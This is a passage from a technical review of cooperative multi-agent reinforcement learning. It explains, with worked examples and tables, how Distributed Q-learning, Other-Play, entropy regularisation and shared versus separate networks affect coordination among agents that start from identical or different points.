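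### Optimism without a joint table

Two years later, Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced Distributed Q-learning, which finds the best joint policy with independent learners if nothing in the environment is random. Each agent assumes that a poor result was a teammate's doing and ignores it. After each step it calculates a sample $y$, which is the reward plus the discounted value of its own best action in the next state, and makes the update

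$$q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \max\{\,y,\; q_i(s,a_i)\,\}$$

All values start at zero and can only rise, which assumes that no reward is negative. If rewards can be negative, the values start at the lowest possible return instead. Each agent also stores one action per state as its policy. It replaces the stored action with the one it has just played only when its best value for that state rises.

The two robots at the obstacle can use this method if their values start at −10. Suppose they explore in the following order.

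| Joint action tried | Reward | Best value in both tables | Robot 1 stores | Robot 2 stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, right | 0 | 0 | left | right |
| right, right | 10 | 10 | right | right |
| left, left | 10 | 10 | right | right |
| right, left | −10 | 10 | right | right |

After four attempts, both robots' tables give left and right a value of 10, the same tie as before. The stored actions still match, because both robots stored "right" on the same attempt and neither has found a higher value since.

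The general proof compares the agents with an imagined central learner that has a table $Q$ of values for joint actions, the same starting values and a learning rate of 1.

1. The central entries never fall. A joint action always gives the same reward and leads to the same next state, so its entry changes only when the best value of the next state changes. Every entry starts at the lowest possible level, so the first changes are upwards, and a rise in one entry can only raise others.
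2. Each agent's value for an action equals the highest central entry that contains this action. This is true at the start. When the team plays $\mathbf{a}$, the central learner sets one entry to $r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q(s',\mathbf{a}')$. No entry falls, so the highest entry containing $a_i$ becomes the larger of its old value and this new one. The agent's own update gives the same number.
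3. Each agent's best value in a state therefore equals the highest central entry for that state. It is the same for all agents, so it rises for all of them at the same moment.
4. At that moment each agent stores the action it has just played. Together the stored actions form a joint action that the team really played and that has the highest central value.

If the agents keep trying every joint action in every state, the central table approaches the true values. Once its errors are smaller than the action gap, the stored joint action is optimal in every state.

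The agents do not always need identical starting values. In a task that ends after a fixed number of steps and never returns to an earlier state, each agent's starting values only need to be below the true value of the best joint action in each state. In a final state, every agent's best value reaches the true maximum when the team first plays an optimal joint action, whatever lower values the agents started with. The same then holds for the states one step earlier, and so on back to the start. If the starting values are too high, the guarantee fails. For example, robots that start at 20 keep whatever actions they stored at the beginning, because their best values never rise.

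### Why chance breaks the method

An agent that ignores every poor result can overestimate an action whose reward is random. Matignon and colleagues discuss a version of the climbing game in which the joint action worth 7 gives a random reward with the same average. Suppose the reward is 14 or 0 with equal probability. The first time it is 14, both agents record 14, store their second actions and never change them, because no other joint action gives more than 11. Their average reward is then 7 instead of 11.

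Random transitions cause the same error. If a joint action reaches an excellent state once in a hundred attempts, the agents value it as if it always led there. *Logical Team Q-learning* (2020) notes that the algorithm performs very poorly in such settings. Private noise also breaks step 3 of the proof, since one robot may measure its highest reward when both go left and the other when both go right.

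Hysteretic Q-learning is a compromise that uses a normal learning rate when the new sample is higher than the estimate and a smaller one when it is lower. If the downward rate is a tenth of the upward one and both are small, the estimate for an action that gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability settles near $14/1.1 = 12.7$. The agents therefore still prefer it to an action worth 11. A larger downward rate corrects this mistake but makes the agents more sensitive to their teammates' exploration.

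### Holding policies still

An independent learner can average out randomness if its teammates stop changing while it learns. Arslan and Yüksel (2017), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, divide time into exploration phases that start and end at the same time for all agents. All policies stay fixed within a phase, so ordinary Q-learning converges to the right values for that phase. Their algorithm is the synchronised predecessor of the one described earlier and uses the same random exploration, tolerance and inertia.

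In a team, this process leads to an equilibrium. If one agent switches to a better reply while the others keep their policies, the common return rises. The number of deterministic joint policies is finite, so these improvements must eventually stop, and they can stop only at an equilibrium. Inertia ensures there is always some chance that only one agent changes at a time.

Arslan and Yüksel prove that, with long enough phases, the agents are at an equilibrium with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ at any sufficiently late time. If the phases grow fast enough, the joint policy converges to an equilibrium with probability 1. The agents must be able to reach every state from every other, and their tolerance and exploration rates must be positive but below limits that depend on the game. The agents do not need identical starting values, since each may reset its table to any values within a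 fixed range before every phase.

In a simulation of a two-state prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the two agents have different rewards, the agents made 1,000 policy updates from each of 16 starting joint policies. They were at an equilibrium 26% of the time with phases of 10 steps, 93% with phases of 100 steps and 99% with phases of 1,000 steps.

### From an equilibrium to the best joint policy

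An equilibrium can be far worse than the best joint policy. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, give a game with two agents and two actions in which one equilibrium pays $-a$ per step, the other pays $a$, and any mismatch pays $-(a+1)$. The difference in return is $2a/(1-\gamma)$, which can be as large as one likes. Their algorithm keeps the phases but gives each agent a way to notice that the team could do better. In terms of rewards instead of the paper's costs, each agent does the following at the end of a phase:

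1. It adds up the learned Q-values of its current policy over all states. This is its score for the phase.
2. It takes the highest score from a window of recent phases and subtracts a small margin. This is its aspiration level.
3. If the new score reaches the aspiration level, it updates its policy as in the earlier algorithm, except that with a very small probability $g$ it picks a policy at random.
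4. If the score falls short, it picks a policy at random with a much larger probability $\kappa$.

The team therefore leaves poor joint policies quickly and optimal ones rarely. The agents see only the state, their own actions and their own rewards. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that at any sufficiently late time the joint policy is optimal with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, if $g$ is small enough and the window and phases are long enough.

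How small $g$ must be follows from an idealised version in which each agent knows whether the current joint policy is optimal. Let $\kappa$ and $g$ be the same for all $n$ agents, and let each agent have $m$ deterministic policies. When the team is at a poor joint policy, the probability that all agents jump to their parts of an optimal one is at least $p = (\kappa/m)^n$. In the long run, the team then spends at least the following share of its time at an optimal joint policy:

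$$1 - \frac{n g}{n g + p}$$

For the two robots at one obstacle, $m=3$, so $\kappa = 0.5$ gives $p = 1/36$, and $g = 0.0007$ gives a share of 95%. With ten states and three actions, each robot has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ policies, and $p$ falls to about $7\times10^{-11}$. The robots would then need about 14 billion phases on average to find one particular joint policy by random jumps alone. Best replies can guide them there much sooner in many games, but the proof does not use this. The guarantee still holds, but for anything beyond very small tasks it gives little indication of what a team will achieve in a realistic time.

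If the designer knows a score that separates the optimal joint policies from all others, the agents can use it as a fixed aspiration level. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that the team then converges to an optimal joint policy with probability 1.

### Averaging over chance but not over teammates

Distributed Q-learning treats bad luck and poor teammates alike. Jiang and Lu (2023), in *Best Possible Q-Learning*, separate them. While the teammates follow one fixed deterministic policy, an agent can average over chance. It then takes the maximum over the different policies its teammates might follow:

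$$Q_i(s,a_i) = \max_{P_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_i}\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a_i'} Q_i(s',a_i')\Big]$$

Each $P_i$ gives the probabilities of the next state under one choice of teammates' actions. In the random climbing game, an agent's second action is worth 7 when its partner plays the matching action, because the agent averages 14 and 0 before it takes the maximum. Its first action is worth 11, so both agents choose correctly.

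As in Distributed Q-learning, the starting values matter. Every entry starts at the lowest possible return, $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, so by induction no entry ever exceeds the true value of the agent's action when its teammates choose the best matching actions. Each full round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so every entry converges to this true value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the largest error falls at least a hundredfold in 44 rounds.

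The agents cannot compute the maximum directly because they do not know their teammates' policies. In the tabular version, Jiang and Lu divide training into epochs. In each epoch, every agent plays a random deterministic policy in some of the states and its greedy policy in the rest, and stores the experience as a separate batch. No agent changes its policy within an epoch, so each batch reflects one fixed set of teammate policies. Each agent then repeatedly draws one of its batches, estimates the expected value from it, and raises its table entry if the estimate is higher.

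The convergence theorem assumes exact expected values, but a batch gives only an estimate, and taking the maximum over batches selects the lucky ones. If the agents try the action with reward 14 or 0 ten times per batch, about one batch in 18 averages above 11, and the chance of at least one such batch in 50 is 94%. The agents would then again prefer the joint action with expected reward 7. With 100 tries per batch, an average above 11 almost never occurs. In Jiang and Lu's experiments, very small batches were too inaccurate, while very large ones left too little time to see enough different teammates.

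In tests on 20 randomly generated games with four agents, 30 states and four actions per agent, the method came very close to the best possible return. Ordinary independent Q-learning and its hysteretic version did clearly worse. So did a method in which the agents take turns learning, which guarantees only an equilibrium.

The method saves memory but not data. To see every combination of its own action and its teammates' actions, an agent needs at least as many batches as there are joint actions, which is 256 in these games and 279,936 for the seven agents with six actions each. Jiang and Lu therefore say the method needs about as much data as Q-learning on the joint table.

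The method also does not settle ties. The theorem requires a single optimal joint policy, because each agent takes the action with its highest value. The robots at the original obstacle would both learn 10 for left and 10 for right, so they would still have no way to coordinate their choices. They cannot use the switching rule from Distributed Q-learning either. Each agent revisits its old batches in its own random order, so the agents' best values rise at different moments.

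To break ties, Jiang and Lu add a tiny random reward that depends on the current and next state and stays fixed throughout learning. If "both left" and "both right" lead to different states, one of them becomes slightly better. The agents must all use the same random function, which makes it a form of shared randomness. Tied joint actions that lead to the same next state would remain tied.

Jiang and Lu describe their algorithm as the first decentralised one with guaranteed convergence to the optimum in random environments. The team-optimal algorithm from 2021 already guaranteed this, though only with probability close to 1. It also handles ties between optimal joint policies, because agents that have settled on one have no incentive to leave it.

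### Improving a random policy step by step

The learners above choose actions from a table of values. Many practical systems instead adjust the probabilities of the actions directly. A popular example is independent PPO, in which each agent runs proximal policy optimisation, a standard single-agent algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in each update. It often works well, but Su and Lu (2022), in *Decentralized Policy Optimization*, point out that it has no convergence guarantee for a team, because each agent improves its policy as if the others stayed the same, when they all change at once.

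Su and Lu derive a lower bound on how much the team's return $J$ changes when all $N$ agents update together:

$$J_{\text{new}} - J_{\text{old}} \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\frac{1}{N}L_i - M\sqrt{D_i} - C D_i\Big]$$

Here $L_i$ is the gain that agent $i$ would expect if the others did not change, and $D_i$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's old and new policies in any state. The constants are $M = 2A/(1-\gamma)$ and $C = 4\gamma A/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $A$ is the largest difference between the value of a joint action and the average value in the same state. The sum splits into one term per agent, so each agent can maximise its own term without knowing anything about the others. An agent can always get zero by leaving its policy unchanged, so no maximised term is negative and the team's return never falls.

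The bound is correct, but agents that followed it exactly would never change their policies. The expected gain $L_i$ is at most $M$ times the total variation distance between the old and new policies. This distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities, in the state where that sum is largest, and it is at most $\sqrt{D_i}$. The first part of an agent's term is therefore at most $M\sqrt{D_i}/N$, while the penalty is at least $M\sqrt{D_i}$. Every change scores below zero, so the best choice is always to keep the old policy.

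In the two-robot example, if each robot goes left or right with equal probability, robot 1 would gain by going left more often. Raising that probability by a small amount $x$ gives $L_1/2 = 2.5x$, but the penalty is at least $35x$, because the largest difference $A$ is 12.5 and so $M = 25$.

Su and Lu say only that the exact constants would make the steps small. Their practical algorithm replaces $M$ and $C$ with coefficients that each agent adjusts to keep its policy changes near a target size, and they acknowledge that this version may lose the guarantee. In a random game with 100 states, six agents and five actions each, it did better than independent PPO but stayed well below the best possible return. The experiments support using the algorithm as a heuristic, but the theorem doesn't explain why it works.

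### When the starting point decides the outcome

Even an agent that climbs the exact gradient of the team's reward can end at the wrong place. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, illustrate this with one state and two actions. The pair (a, a) pays 2, (b, b) pays 1 and a mismatch pays 0. If agent 1 chooses a with probability $p$ and agent 2 with probability $q$, the expected reward is

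$$J(p,q) = 2pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p - q + 3pq$$

The slope with respect to $p$ is $3q - 1$, and the slope with respect to $q$ is $3p - 1$. If both probabilities start below 1/3, both slopes are negative, so both agents choose a less and less often until they always play (b, b). Neither agent can tell from its own slope that a joint move to (a, a) would double the reward. A central controller that set the probability of each pair would not have this problem, because its reward is linear in those probabilities and so has no local maximum below the best one.

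Identical starting points do not guarantee that the agents reach the better pair. Two agents end at the worse pair if both start at 0.3 and at the better pair if both start at 0.5. If they start at different points and take very small steps of equal size, the outcome depends on $p + q$, and they reach the worse pair whenever this sum is below 2/3. Starting points drawn uniformly at random therefore lead to the worse pair 22% of the time.

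Hidden states cause a further difficulty, because a point where the gradient is zero need not be an equilibrium. In Zhang and colleagues' other example, a marker moves along three positions, and the team earns 1 whenever the marker is at either end. One agent pushes it left or right but cannot see where it is. If the agent pushes left half the time, the marker is at an end two thirds of the time. By symmetry, the gradient at this policy is zero, so gradient ascent leaves the policy unchanged. Yet pushing left only a quarter of the time would raise the average reward from 0.67 to 0.77.

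The remedy is to reward randomness. The agents maximise $J$ plus a weight $\iota$ times the entropy of each agent's policy, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The entropy term curves downwards everywhere, so with a large enough weight it outweighs the curvature of $J$, and the sum has a single peak. The agents reach this peak from any starting point in the region that the theorem covers.

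Working out the two-action game for several weights shows the effect on agents that both start with a 0.1 probability of a.

| Weight $\iota$ | Final probability of a | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| 0.35 | 0.997 | 1.99 |
| 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.66 |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.98 |

The inferior peak is still present at a weight of 0.3 but gone at 0.35. Above that, more randomness only lowers reward, because the agents keep choosing b some of the time.

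Zhang and colleagues prove convergence to the peak of the combined objective rather than to the best joint policy for the original reward. Their proof requires the weight, multiplied by the smallest importance the designer gives any local state in the entropy term, to exceed a bound on the curvature of $J$. The probability of each action must also never fall below a fixed minimum during learning. Agents exchange information with their neighbours in a network, and their influence on one another must fade quickly with distance. More data cannot remove all of the final error, because each agent sees only its neighbourhood and approximates the values there.

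In the two-action game, the curvature condition would require a weight above 1.5. At that weight the agents earn slightly less than they would at the worse pair. A weight of 0.35 would work much better, but choosing it requires knowing the payoffs, which the agents are trying to learn.

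## Do identical starting points help or hurt neural-network agents?

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to calculate action values or action probabilities from its inputs. A designer can give every agent in a team a network with the same starting weights. Many designers also have the team share a single set of weights throughout training, so that every agent learns from the whole team's experience. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe this sharing as common in cooperative learning. It works well when the agents should behave alike but badly when they should behave differently.

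### Copies that need different roles

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study a game in which two agents each choose one of two actions and earn 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. If both agents use the same network, receive the same input and have no label to tell them apart, they have the same action probabilities. If each takes its most probable action, they always match and earn nothing. If each independently takes the first action with probability $\alpha$, they differ with probability $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is at most 1/2.

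The problem gets worse as the team grows. Let $n$ agents each choose one of $n$ actions, and let the team succeed only if all the choices differ. A shared policy takes action $a$ with probability $p_a$. One particular assignment of actions to agents has probability $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$, and there are $n!$ such assignments, so the team succeeds with probability

$$n!\;p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n \;\le\; \frac{n!}{n^n}$$

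The product is largest when all the probabilities equal $1/n$. The best possible success rate is therefore 1/2 for two agents, about 0.09 for four and about 0.0004 for ten.

Sharing one policy can greatly reduce the team's reward even when the agents have only two roles to fill. In *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) consider an even number of agents with two actions each. The team earns 1 only if the first half of the agents all choose one action and the second half all choose the other. Separate policies can earn 1 every time, but the best shared policy earns $2/2^n$ on average for $n$ agents, or about 0.002 for ten.

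Agents with equal joint tables do not have this problem. In the game with two agents, "agent 1 takes action 1, agent 2 takes action 2" ties with its mirror image. If it comes first in the shared list, agent 1 plays action 1 and agent 2 plays action 2. Each agent knows its own position in the joint action, which serves as a label. Independent learners with identical tables have no such label, which is why Claus and Boutilier warned against strictly correlated agents.

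Agents with identical networks can also act differently if they see different things. In a card game where players take turns and hold different cards, one network can play every seat without a label identifying each player. Identical networks cause harm when agents in the same situation must choose at the same moment.

### Separate networks with the same starting weights

Giving each agent its own network removes the limit, but the agents still need some way to become different. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 take action 1. In the game that rewards different choices, the average reward is

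$$J(p,q) = p(1-q) + (1-p)q$$

The slope of the team's expected reward is $1-2q$ for agent 1 and $1-2p$ for agent 2. If the agents start with $p = q$ and follow these slopes exactly, both make the same change at every step and remain equal. They end at $p = q = 1/2$, where both slopes are zero and the team earns 1/2, no more than a single shared network could earn.

Any difference between the two agents' starting values would let the team succeed, because each update with step size $\eta$ multiplies the gap $p - q$ by $1 + 2\eta$. If the agents start at $p = 0.505$ and $q = 0.495$ and the step size is 0.01, they take fixed opposite roles after about 230 updates.

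Identical starting points hurt when the agents should act differently, but they help when the team earns 1 for equal choices, as when two robots must pass an obstacle on the same side. With this reward, the slopes are $2q-1$ and $2p-1$, so each update shrinks the difference between $p$ and $q$ and moves $p+q$ further from 1. Agents that both start at 0.6 end up always taking action 1. If one starts at 0.6 and the other at 0.4, exact updates bring both to 1/2, where they match only half the time.

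In practice, agents estimate the slopes from randomly sampled actions, and the resulting noise makes identical agents diverge. Fu and colleagues rely on this noise to show that separate policies can learn an optimal joint action even from a balanced starting point. Identical agents also diverge under Kuba and colleagues' algorithms, which update agents one after another instead of all at once. If both agents start at 0.3, agent 1 raises its probability first and agent 2 responds to the new value, so their probabilities differ after one round.

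Taking turns also prevents a different failure, in which two updates that would each raise the reward on their own lower it when made together. In Kuba and colleagues' example, the reward is the product of two numbers, one drawn by each agent, with averages of −0.25 and 0.25. Agent 1 gains by raising its average and agent 2 by lowering its own. If both move by 1, the largest policy change the example allows, the averages become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls from −0.06 to −0.56. If agent 1 moves first, agent 2 then gains by raising its average too, so the averages become 0.75 and 1.25 and the expected reward rises to 0.94.

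### Adding a label

A remedy that takes fewer resources is to keep one network and add the agent's number to its input. Fu and colleagues compared the options in a grid game where two agents start at opposite ends of a bridge that only one can cross at a time, so one has to step aside. A shared policy without agent numbers scored −0.64, while a shared policy with agent numbers and a pair of separate policies both scored −0.48, the best possible score.

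They also tested QMIX, which gives each agent values for its own actions and combines them into a joint value. It requires the best joint action to consist of each agent's best individual action. In the game that rewards different choices, this is impossible. If an agent's two actions have different values, only one of the two optimal joint actions can have the highest joint value. If every agent's actions have equal values, all four joint actions do too. QMIX scored −1.18 on the bridge, well below the shared policy without labels.

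In ten battle scenarios from the video game StarCraft, adding agent labels to a shared network raised the median win rate in nine. With five marines against six, the rate rose from 35% to 89%. Separate networks reached 44% there, and 13% in a larger scenario where the labelled network reached 91%. Fu and colleagues attribute these lower rates to the number of weights that separate networks have to train. In simulated football, however, separate networks matched or beat the labelled one in five of six scenarios. Fu and colleagues recommend always including agent-specific information and trying separate networks when the team is small.

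In *HyperMARL*, Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that a label often isn't enough. They trained small networks on two games, one rewarding agents for acting differently and the other for acting identically. Each episode had ten steps, and the agents could see the team's previous actions. The table gives average rewards over ten seeds.

| Game | Agents | Separate networks | Shared network | Shared network with labels |
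|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different actions | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Different actions | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Identical actions | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Identical actions | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

No design was best in both games. With sixteen agents, the shared network reached the maximum reward when the game rewarded identical actions, while agents with separate networks almost never agreed on an action. When the game rewarded different actions, the label raised the shared network's reward only from 0.06 to 0.13.

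Tessera and colleagues trace the weakness of labels to conflicting updates. Two agents that see the same thing but need different actions push the shared weights in opposite directions. When the network received only the label, without the observations, the conflict almost disappeared and the agents specialised better. Most tasks need the observations, so the researchers' design separates the two inputs. A second network, called a hypernetwork, receives only the agent's label and produces the weights of that agent's policy, which processes the observations. In 22 scenarios with up to 30 agents, the design performed competitively with six alternatives, and its agents behaved about as differently as agents with separate networks.

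In a related design, *Prism* (Kim, Oh and Kim, 2026) splits each weight matrix into a set of directions and a strength for each direction. All agents share the directions, and each learns its own adjustments to the strengths.

Labels can also lead the network to tie a behaviour to a position in a list instead of to a robot's situation. In *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, Thakur and Singhal (2026) trained teams of three agents to cover three landmarks, using a transformer, a type of network that processes the agents as an ordered sequence. Shuffling the order changed half of the agents' preferred actions. Penalising order dependence during training cut this to 20%, but all three agents then chose the same action on 74% of steps, up from 19%. With four agents, the same penalty made all four choose the same action at every step.

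It is less clear that this uniformity hurt the team. The four uniform agents scored −28, while the agents trained without the penalty scored −58. This comparison is from a single training run, and results for three agents varied widely across three runs. The experiment does show that insensitivity to order can result from all the agents doing the same thing.

### Using a copy to predict a teammate

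Unlike separate networks, shared weights with agent labels let each agent calculate a teammate's action probabilities without a message, by running the shared policy with the teammate's number as input. *ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on this idea.

The method treats the agents as if they decided in a fixed order. Agent 1 chooses its action probabilities. Agent 2 calculates those probabilities and uses them as an extra input to its own choice, and so on down the team. Agent 2 uses only agent 1's probabilities, not the action agent 1 draws, so the agents can still act at the same time.

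In one game, two agents each pick A, B or C. They earn 5 if both pick A, 10 if both pick B and 20 if both pick C, and lose 20 if their choices differ. Suppose each starts with probability 0.6 on A and 0.2 on each of the others. Each agent would then earn −5 on average by picking A, −14 by picking B and −12 by picking C, so agents that respond only to each other's current behaviour settle on A and earn 5. In ACPO, agent 1 learns how agent 2 will reply to each set of probabilities agent 1 might use. Agent 2's best reply to C is C, which earns the team 20, so agent 1 commits to C.

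Matsunaga and colleagues show that the tabular version of their method reaches the best joint policy from any starting policies. The identical copies matter because they let agents predict one another. Agents that see different things can only approximate their teammates' probabilities, so the guarantee does not apply to them. The method still outperformed its competitors in simulated warehouses, StarCraft battles and robot control, and its lead grew with the number of agents.

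### Different seeds, incompatible conventions

Agents from separate training runs can have the opposite problem. A run's random seed determines the starting weights and the random choices made during training. Two runs of the same program with different seeds can each produce an excellent team whose members cannot work with members of the other team.

Researchers often study this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. Each card has one of five colours and a rank from 1 to 5, and the players must build one stack per colour in order of rank, for a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on hints from the others. Under the rules in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (2025)*, a team that makes three mistakes scores 0.

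Teams that train together develop private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity (2023)* gives the example of a "blue" hint that means "play your leftmost card". The code works well between agents that learned it together, but a partner from another training run may take the hint literally or give it a different meaning.

To measure cross-play, researchers train several teams with the same algorithm and different seeds, then pair player 1 from one run with player 2 from another, and vice versa. They compare the average score of these mixed pairs with the self-play score, which each team earns with its own members. A much lower cross-play score means that the teams depend on arbitrary conventions.

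Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give a small example.

| | Agent 2: first | Agent 2: second | Agent 2: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: first** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Agent 1: second** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent 1: third** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A team that trains together settles on "both first" or "both second" and earns 2. Nothing in the game favours one over the other, so about half the teams settle on each. An agent from a "first" team paired with one from a "second" team earns −2, and the average across many pairings of agents from different teams is 0. An agent that always took the third action would earn 1 with any partner.

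### Other-Play

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a training method that steers agents towards choices like the third action. In zero-shot coordination, agents that have not trained together must cooperate at their first meeting.

The method uses the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling its states and actions that leave the rewards and rules unchanged. Swapping the first two actions for both agents in the game above is one symmetry. Swapping two colours throughout a game of Hanabi is another. Ordinary self-play maximises the team's return $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-Play maximises

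$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

where $\phi$ is a symmetry drawn at random and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after the relabelling. To train this way, the program draws a separate relabelling for each agent at the start of every episode. An agent therefore gains nothing from a convention that depends on which colour is which, because its partner sees the colours under other names.

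In the game above, agents who both choose the first action earn 2 when the relabelling leaves the partner's action unchanged and −2 when it swaps that action, for an average of 0. The third action always earns 1, so Other-Play selects it.

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on a game with ten levers. Two players earn a reward if they pull the same lever. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained by self-play chose one of the nine and earned 1 with their own partner, but failed with partners from other runs. Two strangers who each choose among the nine at random match with probability 1/9, for an average reward of 0.11. Other-Play agents pulled the tenth lever and earned 0.9 with both kinds of partner.

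Other-Play does not close the gap between self-play and cross-play in harder games. In three-player Hanabi, its agents scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play, according to *Off-Belief Learning (2021)*. The designer must also know the game's symmetries in advance. Forkel and colleagues note that several incompatible policies for the same game can all be optimal under the Other-Play objective.

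The method seems robust to details of the program. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, another cooperative card game. The versions differed in network type, starting weights, learning-rate schedule and other settings, and each ran with eight seeds. The researchers dropped eleven versions that failed to learn the game well enough. Among the rest, agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from other seeds of the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. Changing the program therefore caused almost no loss of coordination beyond any caused by changing the seed.

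That result covers one game and one algorithm. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent (2025)* objects more broadly that cross-play between seeds is a poor substitute for tests with entirely different agents or with people.

### Making the starting point irrelevant

Forkel and colleagues found a simpler way to make different runs agree, by increasing the entropy bonus, the reward for randomness that Zhang, Shi and colleagues used to remove inferior peaks. Forkel and colleagues' theorem covers agents that store separate action probabilities for every history of observations and follow the exact gradient in very small steps. Any cooperative game of this kind has a threshold for the weight of the bonus, above which every starting point leads to the same joint policy, which respects all the game's symmetries. Agents from different runs are then fully compatible.

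In the three-action game, the threshold lies between 1.0 and 1.2. At a weight of 1.2, the calculated policy takes each of the first two actions with probability 28% and the third with probability 44%. The average reward is only 0.69, because the agents still choose randomly. After training, the designer can make each agent always take its most probable action, a step known as greedification. Both agents then take the third action and earn 1, without the designer needing to know the game's symmetries.

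The approach works well in Hanabi. With a bonus weight of 0.05, Forkel and colleagues' agents, trained by independent PPO, scored almost the same with partners from other runs as with partners from their own run. These cross-play scores were higher than those of all earlier specialised methods.

The approach works less well in Yokai. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) lists these average scores for a nine-card version in which players remember everything they have seen.

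| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Independent PPO, high entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 |

A larger entropy bonus more than doubled the cross-play score, but a large gap remained. Forkel and colleagues found that a bonus strong enough to make every Yokai run converge to the same policy produced an extremely poor policy, even after greedification. They also built a small game in which the method provably misses the best symmetric policy. They recommend testing much larger bonuses than usual. In the kitchen game Overcooked, cross-play could still improve at a weight of 0.5, whereas the earlier studies they cite used at most 0.1.

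### Policies from copies of one language model

Chirra and colleagues instead gave a language model the rules of a game and asked it to write a program that would play well with independently written partners. The model could run and revise its program, but could test it only against itself. Each run began in a fresh session with no access to the other runs, the game's source code or the internet. The researchers made six runs per model and played 1,024 games for every pairing.

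In nine-card Yokai, programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 7.5 in self-play and 7.3 in cross-play, and programs written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.0 in both. In Overcooked V2, a harder version of the kitchen game, language models had the best cross-play scores in all six kitchens tested. In one kitchen, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 194 with their own partners and −30 with partners from other runs, while Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 231 and 218.

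Programs written by less capable models coordinated less well with each other. In Yokai with 16 cards, Claude Opus 5's programs scored 6.1 in self-play but 4.2 in cross-play, while GPT-6 Astra's scored 8.2 and 8.0. Chirra and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which older models wrote each program in a single pass, and those programs coordinated poorly even in simple tasks.

The sessions started from identical weights, but this cannot fully explain their agreement, because programs from different model families also worked together. The instruction to plan for unknown partners probably contributed, since it discourages private codes, but the experiment did not separate its effect from that of the shared weights. Some programs also adapted to their partner during play, so they did not need to start with the same convention. Because these games take many steps and reveal information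 along the way, they are a weaker test of identical starting points than a single simultaneous choice between equal options, where copies have nothing to adapt to.

### Why copies drift apart even with the same seed

If different seeds cause the trouble, two designers could agree on one seed. Two robots could then train copies of the team's network in simulation, each on its own computer, and meet only afterwards. By the lockstep argument, the copies stay identical if every calculation is the same, but this condition is hard to meet with neural networks.

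The order of the data matters more for a network than for a table. When a task ends after one step, a learner can update two different table entries in either order and get the same result. A network uses the same weights for every input, so the updates interfere. Take a network with one weight $w$ that predicts $w x$ for input $x$, starts at $w=0$ and changes $w$ by $0.1 \times (\text{target} - wx)\,x$ after each sample. One sample has input 1 and target 10, and another has input 2 and target 0. If the network learns from the first sample and then the second, $w$ goes to 1 and then to 0.6. In the reverse order, $w$ stays at 0 and then goes to 1. Networks usually learn from random batches of stored experience, so to stay identical the copies must draw the same batches in the same order. This requires shared seeds, as exploration does.

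Even with the same data, computers can get results that differ in the last digit, because they round after every operation. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ gives 0.6. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can vary between runs or between chips.

Such an error is usually harmless, but training can amplify it when two choices are nearly tied. Suppose each copy trains a shared policy to pass an obstacle on the same side as its partner, for a reward of 1, and goes left with probability $p$. The average reward is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, with slope $4(p - \tfrac12)$. With a step size of 0.01, every update multiplies the distance from 1/2 by 1.04. Suppose rounding leaves one copy $6 \times 10^{-8}$ above 1/2 and the other the same distance below, which is a typical error in the 32-bit arithmetic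 that networks often use. The copies then reach opposite conventions after about 400 updates. Each scores perfectly in its own simulation, but the two robots choose opposite sides when they meet. If both had started at 0.51, rounding could not have changed the outcome.

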